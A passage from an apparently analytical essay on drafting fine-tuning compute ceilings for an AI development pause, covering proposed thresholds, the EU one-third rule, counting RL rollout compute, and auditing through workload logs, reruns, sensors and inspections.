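| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | licence for changes that increase capability |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | none |

The compute thresholds in the training bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and only MIRI gives a number for fine-tuning. Miotti and colleagues regulate fine-tuning by its effect on capability.

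If a treaty has no separate rule for fine-tuning, the effect of its general limit on fine-tuning depends on whether the limit applies to each run or to all the training a model has ever had. If it applies to each run, a ban above 10²⁵ FLOP allows fine-tuning runs a hundred times larger than MIRI would allow. A ban above 10²⁷ allows runs ten times larger than the estimate for Grok 4's RL, so at present it would restrict nothing. If the limit applies to all of a model's training, the 30 or so models that had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025 could have no further training under a 10²⁵ limit, not even to repair a fault, while a model at 9 × 10²⁴ could still use another 10²⁴ for any purpose. A drafter would want neither result, so a pause needs a separate compute limit for fine-tuning.

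Miotti and colleagues also cap the speed of computing clusters at 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Aguirre caps it at 10²⁰. Neither cap would help, because even at the lower speed a cluster can perform 10²³ FLOP in under three hours.

### The European one-third rule

The nearest thing to an official precedent for a fraction comes from the European Union. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting the training and having a copyright policy. The Act does not specify when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a test, under which a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

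A company that exceeds the threshold may continue, but it must document its changes and the data it used. If the original model is in the Act's "systemic risk" class, which normally means more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is deliberately high, so that most companies can fine-tune models without taking on a provider's duties.

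Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the test covers only downstream companies, which excludes the developers that a pause is mainly about. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life. OpenAI could double the compute in one of its own models through RL, and the test would not apply.

The two purposes also call for different fractions. If the Commission's fraction is too high, some companies avoid paperwork they ought to do, but a pause with too high a fraction would stop little development. For example, a cap of one third of V3's pretraining compute would have let DeepSeek do all of its R1 work six times over.

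The reason the European Commission (2025) gives for using a fraction is more useful to a drafter than the fraction itself. By the six-operations rule, for a model with P parameters, pretrained on D tokens and then modified with d tokens, the fraction is

6Pd / 6PD = d / D

and the size of the model cancels out. One third therefore means a third as many tokens as in the original training, whether the model is large or small. With a fixed number of FLOP, a large model would reach the threshold after fewer tokens than a small one, and the Commission wanted to treat the two equally.

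The European Commission may have first proposed a fixed number. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the April 2025 draft set the threshold at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, apparently for every model. According to Orrick's comparison of the two versions, however, the draft already used the fraction.

The one-third rule appears to have remained unchanged in 2026. The "Digital Omnibus" amended the AI Act in July, but the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) are mostly about deadlines and high-risk uses, and none affects the rule. The Commission's FAQ still gave one third in April 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities, so a revision is possible. The guidelines,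 which the Commission published on 18 July 2025 (not in 2026, as Mayer Brown states), are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The same ceiling on two base models

For example, one base model might be trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3, and another with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat more than the estimate for Grok 4.

| Ceiling on fine-tuning | Base model of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Base model of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
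|---|---|---|
| One third of base compute | 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 1% of base compute | 3 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Fixed at 10²³ | 10²³ (3.3% of base) | 10²³ (0.02% of base) |
| 1% or 10²³, whichever is lower | 3 × 10²² | 10²³ |

How strict a 1% cap is depends on how much compute was used to train the original model. For the larger model, 1% is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than DeepSeek used to train R1, including V3's pretraining (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, by MIRI's figure). For the smaller model, 1% would not cover even R1's fine-tuning. A cap of one third would allow 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the larger model, more than the estimate for Grok 4's RL.

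A fractional ceiling therefore allows the most fine-tuning compute to whoever has already trained the largest model. In this example, the developer of the larger model gets 167 times as much compute as the developer of the smaller one. This suits the Commission, which wants to treat companies alike, but it is nearly the opposite of what a pause needs. The largest models are usually among the most capable, and improvements to them are the most likely to produce something new and dangerous.

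The best argument for a fraction is that the same repair takes more compute on a larger model. Suppose a developer needs 100 billion tokens of training to remove a fault. By the six-operations rule, this takes 2.2 × 10²² FLOP on V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, and 2.4 × 10²³ on a model with 400 billion. A fixed ceiling of 10²³ would therefore allow the repair on the smaller model and forbid it on the larger one, where it probably matters more. But 100 billion tokens is very large for a repair. Supervised fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes a thousandth of the compute and fits under the fixed ceiling on both models. The ceiling can still be a problem for safety training that relies on a lot of RL, but a drafter can exempt approved repairs. That seems better than giving every large model fifty times the allowance for any purpose.

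A fixed number can be too loose for small models, because 10²³ FLOP may be as much as a small model's entire pretraining. This hardly matters if the pause is about the frontier, since small models are far from it. A drafter who is concerned about small models, perhaps because they are easy to copy and misuse, can take the lower of the two limits, as in the last row. The fraction then sets the limit for base models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the fixed number sets it for those trained with more.

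### A fraction of what?

A drafter who still prefers a fraction has to define the compute it is a fraction of. The Commission's guidelines use the training compute of the "original model", which for models with systemic risk includes pretraining, earlier fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data. For a model like Grok 4, whose RL used about as much compute as its pretraining, counting both roughly doubles the allowance. Using pretraining compute alone is safer, because a developer would not get a larger allowance for having already done a lot of fine-tuning.

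The drafter also has to fix the figure at the start of the pause. Otherwise a developer can treat each fine-tuned version as the original for the next one, and the allowance compounds. The total compute in the model would more than double after eight rounds at 10% each, or after three rounds at one third each. A fraction also gives developers a reason to rush through one more large pretraining run before an announced pause starts, because a bigger base model brings a bigger allowance throughout the pause.

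A fraction is also harder to check, because few companies publish their pretraining compute. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so an outsider can work out only that 1% of the total for those models is less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under MIRI's fixed limit of 10²³ FLOP, an auditor who finds 3 × 10²³ FLOP of fine-tuning knows that the developer has broken the rule. Under a fraction, the auditor also has to estimate the compute used in a pretraining run that may have ended a year before the pause began, and the developer gains by overstating it. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%. If a pause did the same, a developer could report 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a base model that took 3.5 × 10²⁶. At 1%, the overstatement alone would allow 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of extra fine-tuning, fifteen times MIRI's limit.

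The Commission has a sensible fallback for companies that cannot find out or estimate the compute used to train the model they are modifying. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. For the larger model in the table, the fallback threshold is about fifty times lower than the one based on the model's actual compute. A pause could apply the same idea to the developers themselves, with a low fixed ceiling for everyone and a higher one only for those who prove their base model's compute to an inspector.

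A ceiling set as a fraction of pretraining compute or as a fixed number doesn't account for how much RL a model has already had, which may matter more than either. On Toby Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 16 percentage points to a mathematics score, so increasing RL compute from R to R + r adds about 16 × log₁₀(1 + r/R) points. Another 10²³ FLOP of the same RL would add less than a hundredth of a point for a model that has already had 10²⁶ FLOP, but about 17 points for one that has had 10²². A ceiling of 10²³ FLOP is thus very tight for a company that wants to continue the RL it has been doing, but generous for anyone starting from a base model with little RL.

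A drafter could set the ceiling as a fraction of earlier RL compute. On this curve, a 10% ceiling would limit the gain to about 0.7 points. I wouldn't put a number like that into a rule, because the curve describes one company's methods on one kind of problem. A developer that switches to a better method, or to a subject in which the model has had little RL, may again get large gains from little compute.

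### How better algorithms loosen the ceiling

Even a well-chosen ceiling gets looser with time. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP changes as follows:

| Years into the pause | What 10²³ FLOP achieves, in first-day FLOP | FLOP needed to match 10²³ on the first day |
|---|---|---|
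| 0 | 10²³ | 10²³ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 2 | 9 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²¹ |

After two years, a fixed-number ceiling allows nine times as much effective compute for fine-tuning. A ceiling set as a fraction of the base model's compute loosens at the same rate, because that compute stays fixed while each FLOP of fine-tuning achieves more.

The factor of three is uncertain because it comes from research on pretraining, and fine-tuning methods may improve faster or slower. MIRI adds that more recent data point to a much faster trend. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. They are particularly worried about an invention that makes much better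 use of fine-tuning compute, which might come with little warning.

The right-hand column matters most for enforcement. Soon after the second year, a developer could use less than 10²² FLOP to match a run that took 10²³ FLOP on the first day. Monitoring under MIRI's draft treaty begins at 10²² FLOP. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s can do that much computation in about a week, and the treaty lets clusters of that size stay outside monitored facilities.

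The fine-tuning limit is fairly vulnerable to secret violations even on the first day. MIRI finds it somewhat reassuring that 16 H100s would need two years to reach its general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would need only 73 days to reach the fine-tuning limit of 10²³. A somewhat larger hidden cluster would be quicker and still hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect facilities with 10,000 H100s or more, if nobody is trying to hide them, but that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment. At the speed assumed earlier, those 100 chips would do 10²³ FLOP in about a month. A ceiling this low can constrain companies that inspectors already visit, but it offers much less protection against a secret project.

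MIRI's treaty would address better algorithms by banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence and by limiting training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it workable here because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Still, restricting research is far more intrusive than counting FLOP, and a national government that wanted a two-year pause might well refuse to do it.

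Without research restrictions, the ceiling has to come down. Dividing it by three each year, or halving it about every seven and a half months, would cancel the estimated trend. Safety work could still fit under the falling ceiling, provided that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for repairs at the same rate. Heim and Koessler point out that there can also be reasons to raise a threshold, for example if the models it covers turn out to pose little risk.

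It therefore matters who has to act to change the number. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. If either refuses, the old ceiling returns and keeps getting looser. A drafter could instead write the yearly reductions into the rule from the start, so the two governments would have to agree to stop them.

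## Counting the compute and auditing the count

A ceiling of 10²³ FLOP needs a list of the operations that count towards it. The list hardly matters for pretraining, because nearly all the work is one kind of arithmetic on one stream of text. But reinforcement learning (RL) mixes several kinds of work, often on different machines, and whether a run is legal can depend on which of them count.

### One run, four totals

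To predict a token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, so a forward pass through the network takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP. The six-operations rule comes from adding the two, for a total of about 6. Generating a rollout needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2.

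Suppose a model has 10¹¹ active parameters, and the developer has it answer 10⁶ prompts 16 times each, at an average of 10⁴ tokens per answer, for a total of 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens. Training on them once takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹¹ = 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, and generating them takes another 3.2 × 10²². Under a limit of 10²³ FLOP, the run is legal if only training counts, but 28% over the limit if generation counts too.

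Researchers usually count both. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses 8 FLOP per parameter for each RL token, and applies it to the tokens of the prompt as well as the answer, because the model has to process both. Many RL methods also run every rollout through a frozen copy of the original model, to stop the new version from drifting too far. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes this extra pass, as does *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which arrives at 10 FLOP per parameter per token. If another model scores the answers, *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) adds its forward pass too. For the example run, with a scoring model as large as the model in training, the total doubles:

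| Work included | FLOP per parameter per token | FLOP for this item | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the rollouts | 6 | 9.6 × 10²² | 9.6 × 10²² |
| Generating the rollouts | 2 | 3.2 × 10²² | 1.28 × 10²³ |
| Comparison with the frozen copy | 2 | 3.2 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Scoring by another model | 2 | 3.2 × 10²² | 1.92 × 10²³ |

The formulas are approximations that researchers use to compare methods, and they leave out some compute that a legal limit might have to count. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), for instance, omits activation checkpointing, in which a developer saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. In the example, this recomputation could add as much as 3.2 × 10²² FLOP.

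The constants are also debatable. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular shortcut, the developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* assumes that this takes about 85% of the usual training compute. But a simple count of operations gives two thirds, because the developer can skip the part of the backward pass that computes changes to the frozen parameters. With rollouts included, the example run comes to 1.14 × 10²³ FLOP using the first constant and 9.6 × 10²² using the second, so the choice of constant alone would decide whether the run was legal. A rule therefore needs an annex that states the formula.

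A developer could also undercount by accident. *Planner-R1* (2025) reports that VERL, a common tool for RL training, measures the compute used to update the model but not the compute used for rollouts or for the frozen copy. A developer who copied VERL's total into a compliance report would leave out at least a quarter of the example run's compute.

### When generation is most of the work

The ratio of three to one between training and generation holds only if the developer trains once on every rollout. Developers often discard some, for example when all 16 answers to a prompt are right and there is nothing to learn from comparing them. If the developer in the example trained on only a quarter of the rollouts, training would take 2.4 × 10²² FLOP and generation would still take 3.2 × 10²². A rule that didn't count generation would then miss more than half of the run's compute.

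A rule that counts only backward passes would miss all the compute used by evolution strategies. This alternative to ordinary RL makes small random changes to the model's parameters, generates answers with each variant and moves the parameters towards the variants that scored well. It has no backward pass, so the whole process uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares the two approaches. The evolution runs used 90,000 rollouts each and the ordinary RL runs 19,200, yet the RL runs took 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations, because they needed five times as much compute per token and their rollouts were longer. An auditor therefore can't estimate compute from the number of rollouts.

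Rollouts also make it harder to predict a run's total compute. Models often learn to write longer answers as RL proceeds. If answers in the example run grew from 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and averaged 10,000, a developer who budgeted from the first day's answers would use two and a half times the planned compute. So a developer near the limit has to keep a running count of tokens and be ready to stop early.

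MIRI's draft treaty doesn't settle the question. Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", by gradient-based methods or other kinds of search, and name RL and self-play as examples. This covers evolution strategies. The natural reading also covers rollouts, since RL can't happen without them. But the definitions never mention rollouts, and the limit applies to "training computation", so a developer that generates rollouts on separate servers could argue that this is ordinary use of a model. One more sentence would close the gap:

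> *Fine-tuning compute includes every operation used to generate, score or select the data on which the model trains, on any machine.*

The draft handles number formats well. Chips run about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in the 16-bit format usual for training, so a developer might want to count each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit operation. The draft requires developers to report the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

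### Compute outside the run

Even a complete count of one run leaves out work that a developer can do before it, after it or on another model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes rules for several such cases. It was written with the European AI Act and a since-rescinded US executive order in mind, whose thresholds triggered duties such as reporting and testing. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a more general rule, which counts every computation that could have changed the final model, including those used to produce its training data. The count goes back to a point where a human significantly changed the material.

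**Successive runs.** MIRI's limit applies to single runs, and the obvious remedy is to add up all the fine-tuning of a model. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They derive the figure from research on pretraining. Loss varies randomly by about 1%, so one can be confident of an improvement only if loss falls by about 2%. Under the scaling law they use, this takes 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144).

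Adding up the compute is right, but the 15% floor would be a mistake in a pause. Loss barely differed between GPT-4o and o3, although o3 was far more capable, and all of DeepSeek's work on R1 used only 5.5% as much compute as pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a floor because full counting would burden small developers. In December 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. But a pause aimed at frontier developers could exempt small developers by name or size, and a frontier developer can keep a running total for each model without much trouble.

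A developer might do twenty runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP and keep only the best model. Aguirre would not count trials that a human judged and discarded, so the total would be 9 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI counts "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" (trying many training settings to see which works best) as a training run, which would make the total 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's approach is better for a pause, because choosing the best of twenty models is a way to improve a model, and the developer learns from the nineteen failures what to try next. But it also uses up part of an honest developer's allowance when the developer tests a safety repair on a small scale first or loses a run to a hardware fault. A drafter could reduce this harm by refunding the compute used in crashed runs and allowing a small separate budget for pilots.

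**Synthetic data.** A developer can have a model write thousands of solutions, keep the correct ones and train on those. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) includes the rejected attempts in its compute totals. With the example model, training on 10⁶ accepted solutions of 10⁴ tokens each would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If each accepted solution took 20 attempts, generating them would take 4 × 10²² FLOP, nearly seven times as much. The AI Act's Recital 111 counts synthetic data generation towards a model's training compute, and Aguirre counts all computation used to prepare fine-tuning data. To report this honestly, developers would have to record where every dataset came from, including those they bought. If ten models share a dataset, the rule also has to specify whether to count the full amount for each one. Counting it in full is safer, because a developer could otherwise shrink each model's share by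 fine-tuning nine models it didn't need.

**Distillation.** Aguirre adds all the training compute of the larger "teacher" model to that of the model that learns from it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose either applying the rules to any model whose teacher exceeds the threshold or lowering the threshold about tenfold for distilled models, because such models may need about a tenth of the compute. The tenfold figure is rough, since the examples they cite range from savings of 60% to a model that needed fifty times less compute.

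These rules fit a fine-tuning ceiling poorly, as the s1 experiment shows. It used about 10¹⁹ FLOP and a thousand examples from a Gemini model. A tenfold cut to 10²² FLOP would still allow a thousand such runs. Counting the compute used to train the Gemini model would almost certainly forbid even one, along with a great deal of safety training, because developers often have a stronger model write the examples of good behaviour. If the stronger model belongs to another company, an honest developer may be unable to find out how much compute was used to train it.

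Aguirre's method needs a starting date for a similar reason. Applied in full, it counts the base model's pretraining, so every fine-tuned frontier model would immediately exceed 10²³ FLOP. A pause could instead count only the upstream computation done after it began. That would cover new synthetic data, new trials and new teacher models, but not the training of teachers that already existed. A drafter who wants to stop distillation from existing models is better off restricting the data than counting the compute.

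Developers can average the parameters of several fine-tuned versions of a model to get one that combines some of their strengths. If ten versions have each had 9 × 10²² FLOP of fine-tuning, each is legal, but the merged model is the product of 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Under Aguirre's method, the fine-tuning of all ten counts toward the merged model's total. This is simple to add up if one company made all of them, but someone who merges models downloaded from the internet may not be able to find out how much fine-tuning each has had.

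Expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to an existing model and training the larger network. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training a model of that size from scratch. They would therefore lower the threshold to a half or a fifth of its normal value, so a 10²³ ceiling would become 5 × 10²² or 2 × 10²². Few safety repairs require a bigger network, so the lower threshold would hinder honest developers little. A drafter could also forbid expansion outright during a pause.

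**Extra compute for answers.** Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request has about the same effect as increasing training compute a hundredfold, and they would add the equivalent training compute to the model's total. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses a thousand times the normal compute to answer would then count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

Counting the compute a model uses to answer requests makes some sense for a reporting duty but very little for a fine-tuning ceiling. A developer could exceed the ceiling without changing any parameters, and so could a customer who set the model to think longer. The amount of training compute that answering compute can replace also varies by subject. In mathematics and programming, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute per request can replace a 1,000-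 to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. It seems better to leave answering compute out of the ceiling and hold it at a set level in the capability tests.

### Workload logs and outside auditors

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, contains the most detailed plan so far for auditing compute use. The plan would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable, but a cap on fine-tuning compute would need much the same records.

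Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, chip type, hours, model and data. For any use of a model, the log would also record whether the output feeds into training. Jobs that start other jobs would link to them, so an auditor could trace a training run back to the agent or employee that launched it. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, classify the jobs using both AI and human judgement, and estimate how much compute sat idle. It might publish the result every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't improve capabilities. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure.

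In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a company that isn't slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers whose conversations the company later trains on. Safeguards, other research and idle chips make up the rest.

Dean and Larsen think this basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have much more to gain from cheating. They are particularly worried about compute missing from a company's records and capabilities work labeled as something harmless. They argue that additional measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. No company has yet run the scheme, so this is a prediction.

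Even if the 6% error figure is right, it is far too large for a ceiling like MIRI's. At the speed assumed earlier, a company with 100,000 H100s does about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks, and 6% of that is 3 × 10²⁴, or thirty times the MIRI limit. If the 6% applied only to a capabilities budget of 20% of the company's compute, the error would still be six times the limit. To find one illegal run of 10²³ FLOP, an auditor would have to account for all but 0.2% of the compute. An error of 6% is good enough for a cap on the share of compute that goes to research, but an auditor who enforces a fixed ceiling has to trace individual runs.

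The units also cause trouble, because Dean and Larsen's logs record chip-hours while a ceiling is in FLOP, and chips do fewer useful operations per second when generating text than when training. If generation runs at 10% of an H100's peak speed and training at 40%, the example run needs about 89,000 chip-hours for rollouts and 67,000 for training. The rollouts are then a quarter of the FLOP but more than half of the chip-hours. An auditor who converted all the hours at training speed would get 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 1.28 × 10²³. The logs include token counts for generation, so the auditor can apply the formula to those and use the chip-hours to check whether the token counts are plausible.

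### Rollouts that look like customers

Rollouts are also hard to distinguish from customer traffic, because chips do the same arithmetic for both. Dean and Larsen count rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents, and separate them from customer traffic by the account that sent the request. A dishonest developer could get around this by setting up fake customer accounts or sending its prompts through a friendly company. For a company with 100,000 H100s that uses 19% of its compute to serve customers, the example run's rollouts would add about 1.4% to customer traffic, which is probably less than that traffic varies from week to week.

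An auditor has some clues for identifying rollouts, since they come in batches of answers to the same prompt and those answers have to be sent back to a training job. But Dean and Larsen's log has no transcripts for business customers whose conversations the AI company has agreed by contract not to keep. If a developer disguised its rollouts as this kind of traffic, the log would contain only their token counts.

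A drafter can avoid part of the problem by counting rollout compute at the training job. If the rule counts a flat 8 or 10 FLOP per parameter for every token that enters an RL training job, the auditor needs to watch only the training cluster, and it doesn't matter who seemed to request the rollouts. The flat rate would miss discarded rollouts, unless the drafter raised it to allow for the typical number discarded. It would also miss evolution strategies, which have no separate training job.

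### Rerunning the work and watching the chips

Logs contain only what the company entered. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor has to verify both that the visible compute was used as the company claims and that there is no hidden compute. Different tools suit these two tasks.

For visible compute, MIRI's draft lists "rerunning of declared workloads". The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training, together with the data, the code and the random numbers used. The auditor picks intervals at random, repeats those stretches of training on trusted chips and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. If the auditor repeats 1% of the intervals, a developer that falsified 100 intervals has a 63% chance of getting caught, and one that falsified 300 has a 95% chance. The rerun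 takes about 1% as much compute as the original training run.

RL is harder to rerun than pretraining. Small rounding differences between chips can change a word early in a rollout and everything after it, and an agent that used a website last month may find a different page today. The auditor can instead feed the recorded text through the saved model and check that the model was likely to produce it. This takes a single forward pass, but it can't show whether the developer generated other rollouts and left them out of the log.

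Sensors can help find undeclared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a coil around a chip's supply cable to measure the electric current going into the chip during 23.4 hours of idling, training and ordinary model use. A program learned what idling and ordinary use look like, then flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with ordinary use, the program detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

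That is impressive for a device that needs no access to the chip's software. However, detecting training is simpler than enforcing a fine-tuning ceiling. Kimpson treated all training as forbidden, so detecting any was enough. Under a ceiling, training is legal up to a limit, and the auditor has to know which model it changed and by how much. Rollouts are ordinary use of a model, so the program would probably classify them that way. The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than a thousand an hour. It also depends on an honest sample of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains while the auditor records that sample, the program can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

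Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in verifying that chips only run permitted models and do no training. Lui considers it arguably harder to verify that training stays under a FLOP limit, though this would let some training continue. A pause that permits fine-tuning would therefore need the arguably harder kind of verification.

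None of these tools is ready for a treaty. More than a hundred researchers and engineers discussed reruns, sensors, secure chips and cryptographic proofs at a workshop in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research organisation FAR.AI. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. MIRI expects secure monitoring on chips to take another two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be available within months. Until then, its draft relies on on-site inspectors and requires operators to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

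A voluntary or national pause doesn't need to meet that standard. Resident inspectors with access to logs and staff could enforce a ceiling on a handful of companies now, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. They would catch careless mistakes, and they would deter most deliberate cheating because it would require many employees to keep quiet.

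### How a lower ceiling multiplies the sites

Finding undeclared chips is a separate problem, and it gets worse as the compute cap falls. MIRI's draft lets clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, operate outside monitored facilities. Its estimates of how long these clusters would take to reach a limit assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed, which is about two and a half times the speed assumed earlier. MIRI calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

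At the same speed, one can work out how many chips would break a given ceiling in 30 days. The last column shows how many clusters of that size someone could make from 100,000 undeclared H100s:

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days | Possible sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 20 years | 3,900 | 26 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 years | 390 | 260 |
| 10²³ | 73 days | 39 | 2,600 |
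| 10²² | 7.3 days | 4 | 25,000 |

Each tenfold cut in the compute ceiling makes the smallest dangerous site ten times smaller, allows ten times as many such sites, and makes them harder to find. MIRI thinks that sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and expects difficulty below 100. Inspectors enforcing a ban on large pretraining runs therefore need to find sites that are easy or fairly easy to spot, while those enforcing a fine-tuning limit of 10²³ FLOP need to find sites that could fit in an office.

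Rollouts make small sites more useful, because each rollout can be generated separately. Someone could generate them on dozens of small clusters with slow connections and do only the training in one place. MIRI's draft forbids owners from networking small clusters together or moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring, but inspectors could enforce this only if they knew the clusters existed.

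Lowering the ceiling to keep up with better algorithms makes all this harder. If a drafter divides the 10²³ limit by three after one year, 13 H100s can reach the new limit in 30 days, and 13 is already below MIRI's 16-chip line. MIRI suggests the line might have to come down to 8 chips. After another division by three the next year, four or five chips would be enough, and the treaty would have to track chips almost one by one.

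## Limiting the data, methods and tasks

Even with a perfect count of FLOP, a compute cap can't distinguish between runs of the same size. A limit on data, methods and tasks depends on what a model learns and what it learns from. It can therefore allow the malware-refusal training described earlier but forbid a run like s1, the thousand-example experiment, even though s1 used a tiny fraction of the compute.

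Better algorithms don't weaken a ban on training models for certain tasks, because the ban still applies when the training takes a tenth of the compute. But the ban works only if someone can describe the tasks precisely enough and a model trained on one task gets better mainly at that task.

### What the limit can cover

A drafter can approve a list of methods, ban particular methods, permit certain purposes or permit certain datasets. The table applies five such rules to three runs:

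| Rule | RL to refuse malware requests | RL on programming | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only methods in use before the pause | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| No RL on problems a program can check | allowed if a person or model does the scoring | forbidden | allowed |
| No distillation from stronger models | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Only safety or medical purposes | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
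| Only datasets that a regulator has approved | depends on the review of tasks and scoring | depends on the review of tasks and scoring | depends on the review of examples |

Only the rule about purposes gives the result a drafter would want in all three cases, and it is also the one that relies most on the developer's own description of the work. The bans on methods are easier to check but also easier to get around. If the rule forbids RL on checkable problems, a developer can have another model grade the programs instead of running them. Or it can have the model write 20 solutions to each problem, keep the best one and use it for supervised fine-tuning. On paper no RL has taken place, although the model has still learned from its own scored attempts. A ban therefore has to describe the process and not just name the method:

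> *No developer may train a model on machine-generated answers that a program, a person or another model has scored, ranked or selected, except for a purpose listed in the annex.*

This wording closes both gaps, but it also restricts a great deal of safety training, so the annex of permitted purposes mostly determines which training is allowed.

A ban on distillation from stronger models has to define "stronger", because training on the output of a model that is weaker overall but better at chemistry can still improve chemistry ability. It is simpler to forbid training on the output of any model except the frozen baseline, though this also excludes some good safety data.

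A method ban that covers only the largest models also creates a delayed risk, because developers can keep improving the forbidden method on small ones. Lifland calls the resulting stock of unused improvements a "software overhang". It could cause a burst of progress once regulators approve training again, and other companies and countries could steal the improvements in the meantime.

### MIRI's approved list

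The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most developed rules of this kind. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an "AI Technique Whitelist" maintained by the treaty's technical body. The draft defines methods broadly, including network designs, RL algorithms, and ways of selecting and generating data. It excludes prompting because prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

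Inspectors check a run's code against the list before they approve the run. The technical body approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run, and the developer reports each change it makes. If monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour in one run, the technical body can halt every run of that type.

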